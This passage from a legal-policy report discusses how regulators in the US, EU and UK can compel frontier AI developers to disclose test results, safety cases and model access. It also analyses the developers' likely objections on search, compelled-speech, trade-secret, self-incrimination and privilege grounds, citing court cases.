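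### Rewriting a vague promise

OpenAI's promise to give California "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" can serve as the starting point for a better clause. Suppose the FTC accuses the developer in the example of misdescribing how it tests its models, including those it uses internally, and the two sides negotiate a consent order. The order could say:

1. **Models covered.** This clause applies to any model that the Developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and that its staff use for ordinary work, whether or not the Developer has released it.
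2. **Test results.** Within 30 days of a written request, the Developer shall give the Commission the full results and logs of every test it has run of the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. This includes tests that the Developer repeated or abandoned. If it has not tested for a risk named in the request, it shall say so.
3. **Safety case.** Within 90 days of a written request, the Developer shall deliver a document stating why the model is safe enough for its current use. The document shall set out the main claim, the argument, the evidence, the assumptions, and the findings that would prove the claim wrong. The chief executive shall sign it.
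4. **Access.** Within 30 days of receiving a written test plan, the Developer shall give testers named by the Commission the same access as its own safety testers. If the plan requires it, this shall include a version with specified safeguards switched off. The Developer may require the testers to work on its premises, but shall not restrict them in ways that prevent a proper test.
5. **Checking.** Each year an independent assessor approved by the Commission shall compare what the Developer supplied with its internal records. The assessor shall send the report to the Commission and the Developer on the same day.
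6. **Breach and duration.** Each item that is late or incomplete is a separate violation for each day until the Developer corrects it. This clause lasts ten years.

"Commission" here means the Federal Trade Commission. The clause gives the developer 90 days for the safety case because 30 days is probably too few. It lists what the safety case must contain so that a judge does not have to decide what "adequate" means, which was the problem in LabMD. The fifth paragraph is included because officials cannot demand a test they don't know about.

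If the developer withheld all three items for a year after the deadlines, the penalties could exceed $50 million. That is only about half a percent of its turnover, but the FTC could also ask a court to order compliance.

The developer would probably bargain over the fourth paragraph. It might insist that testers sign confidentiality agreements, or ask for the right to object to a tester who had recently worked for a competitor. The FTC could agree to both without weakening the duty, as long as an objection did not delay the test indefinitely. It should refuse a phrase such as "where commercially reasonable", which would let the developer decide after each request whether it had to comply.

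The same text would need changes elsewhere. In an EU commitment, the three items would have to support a specific mitigation measure, and the Commission would need to be confident that the AI Act covered the model. In a government contract, the first paragraph should name the product and the models used to build or protect it. UK AISI could sign most of the text as a contract today, but it could not attach the sixth paragraph's daily fines without a new statute. It could instead ask the developer to agree to a fixed payment for each day of delay, and an English court would enforce that if the sum was not out of all proportion to the government's legitimate interest in receiving the evidence on time.

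## Answering a developer's legal objections

A developer that accepts an agency's power to make demands can still object to a particular one. It might argue that the demand is excessive, that testing its model is an unlawful search, or that writing a safety case would force it to express opinions it doesn't hold. It might also want to protect its trade secrets, or worry that an honest answer would be used against it. Some of these objections are weak against a request for test results but quite strong against a compulsory safety case.

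### Breadth and relevance

American courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand for information because it is too broad. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Supreme Court upheld the order, requiring only that the agency have authority for the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. It added that an agency could ask even out of "nothing more than official curiosity" about whether a company was obeying the law.

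A company can also object that complying is too burdensome, but this is hard to prove. In FTC v. Texaco (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington expected a company to show that complying would seriously hinder its normal business. A developer with turnover of 10 billion euros would struggle to show this if it only had to submit a folder of test reports.

The developer's best argument is that the word "tests" covers too much. Engineers may run thousands of small automated checks on a model, so a request for every result could include many records with no bearing on safety. The agency would reply that its first request has to be broad because only the company knows which tests matter. An official can avoid most of this dispute by asking first for an index of the tests, then for the full logs of those that concern named risks. The request letter should also identify the model and the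 period it covers.

A developer could also object that the government acted from a bad motive. In United States v. Powell (1964), the Supreme Court said that a judge should not enforce a tax summons issued to harass someone or to pressure them in another dispute. A developer that had recently quarrelled with the administration might cite that case, so officials should record their reasons before they send the letter.

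EU courts pay more attention to the reasons given in the letter itself. In HeidelbergCement v Commission (2016), the Commission suspected cement makers of running a cartel and sent them a long questionnaire about transactions in 12 countries over ten years. The Court of Justice annulled the decision requiring them to answer because its explanation of the suspected infringements was too brief, vague and generic. The Court thought the Commission could have said more, since it had already been investigating for more than two years when it sent the questionnaire.

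The information must also be necessary. In competition cases, information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it asked, that the information would help it establish whether an infringement had occurred. A request may cause some inconvenience. In Qualcomm v Commission (2021), the Court upheld a detailed request even though the chipmaker complained that answering was costly and laborious.

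A developer could cite HeidelbergCement to challenge an Article 91 request that mentioned only "systemic risk" before listing 200 questions. The Commission would reply that it was at an early stage and could not yet describe a suspected breach. That reply should work for a first request, such as those of August 2026, but not after a year of correspondence. The safest request links each group of questions to a duty, for instance by saying that the Commission wants the hacking test results to check whether the provider evaluated the model as Article 55 requires.

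### Is testing a model a search?

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), a city ordinance let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply.

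An official who opens an ordinary customer account and types in questions is probably not conducting a search, since the company offers that access to the public. The model in the example demand is different because only employees can use it. If Congress gave an agency an express right to test such models and made refusal a crime, the developer could argue that it must have a chance to ask a judge to review the demand before the testers log in.

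The government's best answer is the exception that lets officials inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant, under suitable rules. The Court in Patel said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Hotels did not qualify, although they needed licences, because nothing inherent in running one posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could argue that frontier models do pose such a risk. The developer would reply that the industry has few rules so far and that a court should not extend a narrow exception to software. The developer's argument seems stronger at present, but a licensing law based on evidence of serious danger could change that.

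Legislators can avoid the question by providing for review. A statute might give the developer ten days to take its objection to a judge, with no penalty during that time, and require it to keep an unchanged copy of the model and its logs until the judge decides. Patel supports this kind of arrangement, since the Court noted that police who feared tampering could guard a register until the hearing. The statute could allow immediate access in an emergency.

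Giving officials an account with indefinite access to an internal model would also invite a challenge as an unreasonable search. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over listing data every month, because it was probably an unreasonable search. An access order should therefore name the model version, the tests, the testers and an end date. California's quarterly risk summaries are much less vulnerable to such a challenge, because they reveal far less than a bulk transfer of records.

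EU law does not require a court's permission before an inspection. In Deutsche Bahn v Commission (2015), the Court of Justice accepted unannounced inspections without a warrant because judges could review them fully afterwards. But it annulled two later inspections because the European Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before the first inspection, during which they found documents about it. For the same reason, testers who enter a developer's systems to measure hacking ability should not have undisclosed instructions to look for other things. The Commission's rules on access help by limiting the access it can request to what suits the evaluation's objectives.

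### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts what the government can make a company say as well as what it can forbid. Courts apply one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe from the hardest for the government to the easiest:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
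- The Central Hudson test applies to commercial speech, which mainly means speech connected with a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The Zauderer test applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most survive.

The last test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio could require him to say they might still owe other costs. In National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because they concerned abortion, a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other required statements are controversial too. Sokhansanj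 and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

Which test a court applies often decides the case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a judge had refused to block a California law that required social media platforms to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision. The judge had used the Zauderer test, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies address fiercely debated subjects in the state's terms. The appeals court suggested that California could still require platforms to publish their existing moderation policies.

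### xAI's challenge in California

The most important pending case on AI disclosure concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law.

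The judge thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they helped customers compare models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied Central Hudson, although he was inclined to think the law would also have met the easier test. He rejected xAI's argument that the law was really an attempt to influence its models' opinions, because the remark about bias that xAI relied on came from a supporter's argument, not the statute.

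The judge held only that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on Central Hudson. He found "a distinct possibility" that it would win once both sides had produced evidence. Some accounts therefore overstate the decision by treating it as a ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the appeal matters for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because developers could attack almost any disclosure law if the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to summarise training data. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure requirements on drug prices and climate change. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

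xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes its claim that the law forces the company to change its model's answers and to make disclosures about bias. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side with a separate argument about equal treatment. No developer appears to have sued over the three state laws on catastrophic risk.

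### Facts, explanations and opinions about risk

Two Ninth Circuit rulings are the best guide to how much a regulator can require a company to write. The first, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), concerned an Oregon law about drug prices. The law required manufacturers that raised some prices by 10% or more to report their costs, revenue and profit to a state agency and to explain in writing what had led to the increase. The court treated the reports as commercial speech about products on the market and upheld the requirement under *Central Hudson*. One judge dissented because he thought making companies explain their pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech. The industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

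The second ruling, Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez (9 November 2026), concerned California's climate laws. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One was to disclose emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court considered too remote from investment decisions. The other was to report every two years on climate-related financial risk, which compelled companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue.

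Existing test results resemble the first kind of emissions data because they report facts about the company's own work, such as that a model solved 14 of 20 hacking exercises. A safety case is harder to classify. Asking a company why it approved a model for internal use in June is like Oregon's question about a price increase, because the company has to explain a decision it has already made. Asking how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe is more like requiring the climate-risk report.

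A developer that does not sell its model could also argue that disclosures about it are not commercial. Courts treated the disclosures in the drug price and xAI cases as commercial because they related to products that people could buy. The government might answer that investors need to know about a risk that could ruin the company, since the emissions ruling relied partly on investors' interests. That answer is stronger for a published report than for a confidential filing that investors never see.

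Keeping the filing confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem. Developers will cite NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the closest precedent for a compulsory safety case. The Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online services to assess risks to children and give their reports to the attorney general on request. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports would stay confidential, because companies had to "opine on" whether children might see harmful content.

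A regulator can distinguish the ruling on the children's law in two ways. First, that law drew companies into judging other people's speech, whereas a safety case about hacking concerns what a machine can do. Second, keeping the safety case confidential helps to show that the government chose the less intrusive option, even if it doesn't settle which legal test applies. A published report is easier to attack as broader than necessary, because it makes the company speak to the public and can damage its reputation.

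Even under strict scrutiny, the government would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would have more trouble proving that it needed to compel developers, because the court in the climate case suggested voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative. A developer could point to CAISI's testing agreements to show that a voluntary system already exists. The government would need evidence that this system leaves gaps, for example because companies can decline to take part or withhold their internal models.

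California's SB 53 may withstand this objection because it mostly requires companies to publish policies they wrote themselves and summarise assessments they have already carried out. The Ninth Circuit's remarks about existing moderation policies support that approach. A stronger law that required every developer to estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe would give officials more information but would be easier to challenge.

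Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A compulsory safety case could follow that advice fairly closely. The law would require the company to explain its decision, including the evidence and assumptions it relied on and what result would have changed that decision. The company could use its own definition of acceptable risk and state its disagreements, so it would not have to endorse the government's opinion.

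Listing the required contents also helps answer the vagueness objection. xAI complained that nobody could know what a "high-level summary" was, but the judge thought the 12 topics listed after the phrase probably made it clear enough. A statute that required "a safety case" without listing its contents would give a developer a better vagueness argument than xAI had.

### Trade secrets and the public

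A developer does not lose a trade secret by sharing it with officials who keep it confidential, but does lose it if the government publishes it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court explained how this applies to safety data in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984).

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety studies so that it could sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering rivals' applications. The Court accepted that trade secrets could be property, but its answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each study:

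- Between 1972 and 1978, the law had guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as a trade secret. If the agency later broke that guarantee, it could be taking property.
- After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew what might happen to its data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell. It could not reasonably expect secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
- Before 1972, the law had made no clear promise either way, so Monsanto had no claim for that period.

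Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could normally only seek compensation afterwards and could not stop the disclosure.

A frontier developer would argue that its position is stronger than Monsanto's because its internal model needs no government permission, so it gets nothing in return for disclosure. Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002) supports that argument. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, and doubted that letting a company keep selling a lawful product was enough of a benefit in return. The government would reply that a safety regulator can require information about dangerous activities, and that a company has no reasonable expectation of secrecy once the law provides for disclosure.

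LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that AB 2013 covers models released before it was enacted, which could strengthen a takings claim. A statute on test results would be safer from such a claim if it required public disclosure only for tests run after it passed. Developers could still give older results to the regulator in confidence.

xAI has not yet shown which secrets it would lose. The judge found no proof that its datasets, their sizes or its methods of processing them were unique, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, and noted that it could seek compensation later if the state did take its property. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". It probably did not help that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, as Mondaq's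 *When Courts Become the Regulator* reports.

Oregon's experience suggests that companies will often claim secrecy. By May 2020, drug manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the Ninth Circuit noted that the state agency had never published any of the information covered by those claims. An AI regulator with a small staff could not examine claims at that rate. It could ask the developer to submit a public summary and a confidential annex, with a short reason for each item in the annex. The statute should also require the regulator to notify the developer before disclosing anything, so that the developer can go to court while the information is still secret.

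The EU rules already include a procedure for handling claims of business secrecy. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to identify its business secrets and provide an edited version of the material. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections. It must then give its reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. Secrecy therefore rarely justifies withholding test results from the Commission, though it can justify restricting who else sees them.

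### When the safety case admits a failure

Suppose a developer's own tests show that employees can persuade its internal model to help with a cyberattack, and the company kept using the model anyway. An honest safety case would have to disclose this, and the regulator could use the admission to fine the company.

In American law, a company cannot refuse to provide information on the ground of self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court held in Hale v. Henkel (1906) that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against it. The Court held in Braswell v. United States (1988) that an employee who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally, although prosecutors may not tell a jury that he produced them.

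Individuals can still refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. An executive who approved a model despite bad test results might refuse to write or sign the safety case. Under United States v. Kordel (1970), the company then has to appoint someone else who can answer for it without incriminating themselves. Requiring the chief executive's signature creates an unnecessary dispute, so the demand should allow another informed officer to sign.

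EU law gives companies limited protection against self-incrimination. In Orkem v Commission (1989), which concerned the Commission's questions to a chemicals company about a suspected cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force a company to give answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission has to prove the infringement itself. The Court annulled questions that asked the company to describe the purpose of its actions or acknowledge that it had joined an agreement to fix prices.

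Orkem was a competition case, but it rests on the general right to a defence, so it would probably apply to fines under the AI Act. The developer would have to hand over the bad test result and any existing safety case that discussed it, but could refuse to answer "Why did you fail to mitigate this risk adequately?" The Commission could instead ask what the test found, who received the result, what they changed and when.

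An order to write a new safety case raises a harder question under Orkem. The developer could say that, if it has no convincing argument that the model is safe, the order forces it to confess to breaching Article 55. The Commission would reply that it is inviting the developer to defend itself, and that the developer can describe its reasoning without conceding that it broke the law. The Commission seems to have the better argument as long as it asks for the reasons the developer had at the time. Its argument would be weaker if it required the developer to judge whether its own measures were legally adequate.

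English law allows companies as well as individuals to claim the privilege against self-incrimination. Parliament often removes the privilege in regulatory statutes and limits how prosecutors can use the compelled answers. If Britain created a power to demand safety cases, the statute should expressly address the privilege. Otherwise a developer might invoke it to avoid answering questions about a model that had behaved badly.

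### Safety work done through lawyers

A developer might have its lawyers commission the risky tests and then claim that the results are privileged. In the United States, Upjohn v. United States (1981) protects confidential communications between a company's employees and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice, so an engineer's email asking a lawyer about liability may be privileged. It does not protect the underlying facts, such as the number of hacking tasks the model solved.

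American courts also protect some material prepared for litigation. In a 2020 case about a data breach at the bank Capital One, a judge ordered the company to hand over a security firm's report even though lawyers had arranged it. The judge reasoned that the company would have commissioned a similar report anyway. The same reasoning should apply to most developers' test results, because they test models as part of their normal business. An investigation after a serious incident has a better claim to protection.

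Privilege is narrower in EU competition cases than in the United States. Under AM & S Europe v Commission (1982), it covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, made for the purposes of the company's defence. Akzo Nobel v Commission (2010) confirmed that communications with in-house lawyers are not covered. If the same rules apply under the AI Act, the Commission might be able to demand an internal legal memo from California about a bad test result, even if the memo is privileged in the United States. A developer that had to disclose it should object in writing first, because most American courts treat voluntary disclosure to a government as giving up the privilege against everyone else.

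An official can reduce disputes over legal privilege by stating that the demand does not cover legal advice and by asking for a list of any documents the company withholds as privileged, with their dates and authors. The list should separate test data from lawyers' comments. If a report contains both, the company can remove the comments and send the rest.

### Going to court after a refusal

When a developer refuses to comply, an American agency usually has to go to court. A company that objects to an FTC civil investigative demand first asks the FTC to cancel or narrow it, normally within 20 days. If the FTC refuses and the company still does not comply, the agency asks a federal judge for an order. The company risks no penalty for disobeying the demand itself until the judge has ruled, which also satisfies Patel. Under section 705, the Justice Department would ask for the order, but the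 developer could be prosecuted for wilful refusal, so it has a reason to seek a ruling first.

A company that objects to a standing filing duty has to sue the state or agency. The duty continues unless a judge suspends it, which requires the company to show that it will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Appealing a disclosure order does not automatically suspend it either. Complying does not necessarily end the appeal, because under Church of Scientology v. United States (1992) a court can still order officials to return or destroy what they received. That remedy works for a file but is less useful if testers have already learned how a safeguard fails.

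In the EU, a developer has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court's president suspends it. A developer can clearly challenge a decision requesting access to a model this way. It is less certain that a developer can challenge a request for information under Article 91, since companies in competition cases challenge formal decisions and the AI Act mentions only a "request". But the Commission could hardly argue that the request had no legal effect while threatening a fine for ignoring it. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

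The developer also cannot escape a fine by prolonging the case. The Commission normally has five years to impose one, and that period stops running while the EU courts consider its decision.

| Dispute | How long it took | Did the company have to comply meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| HeidelbergCement, EU cartel questions | Five years, 2011 to 2016 | Yes |
| Facebook, EU request for internal documents | About three years, 2020 to 2023, for the first ruling | Partly; the court delayed disclosure of sensitive personal documents until the Commission set up a secure review |
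| Oregon drug price reports | Over five and a half years, December 2019 to August 2025 | Mostly; a court declared the duty invalid in February 2024, and the appeal court reversed that ruling |
| California climate laws | Almost three years from the lawsuit in 2024, with no final judgment | Yes for companies' own emissions; no for climate-risk reports from November 2025 |
| xAI and training data | Over 11 months from the lawsuit in December 2025, with no appeal ruling found | Yes |

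The split result in the climate case is useful to anyone drafting a demand. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that the deadline for companies to report their own emissions stayed at 10 November, the day after the ruling, while the other duties remained on hold. National Law Review reports that the district court still has to decide whether the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions can be separated from the rest of its statute. Legislators can reduce that uncertainty by stating that each duty survives if a court strikes down another.

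By the time HeidelbergCement won, it had answered the Commission's questions and the Commission had closed the cartel case, so the ruling changed little for that investigation. If a court suspended an AI regulator's demand, the delay would be a bigger problem for the regulator, because developers often replace a frontier model within a year. A statute could set a fast timetable for these cases and require the company to preserve the model, its test logs and the relevant emails until the case ends.

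The official sending the example demand should split it into three orders, one each for the test results, the safety case and access, with their own reasons and deadlines. If the developer challenges all three, a judge could suspend the duty to write a safety case and still require the test results by day 30. The official could then use those results to show the judge why the other two demands are necessary.
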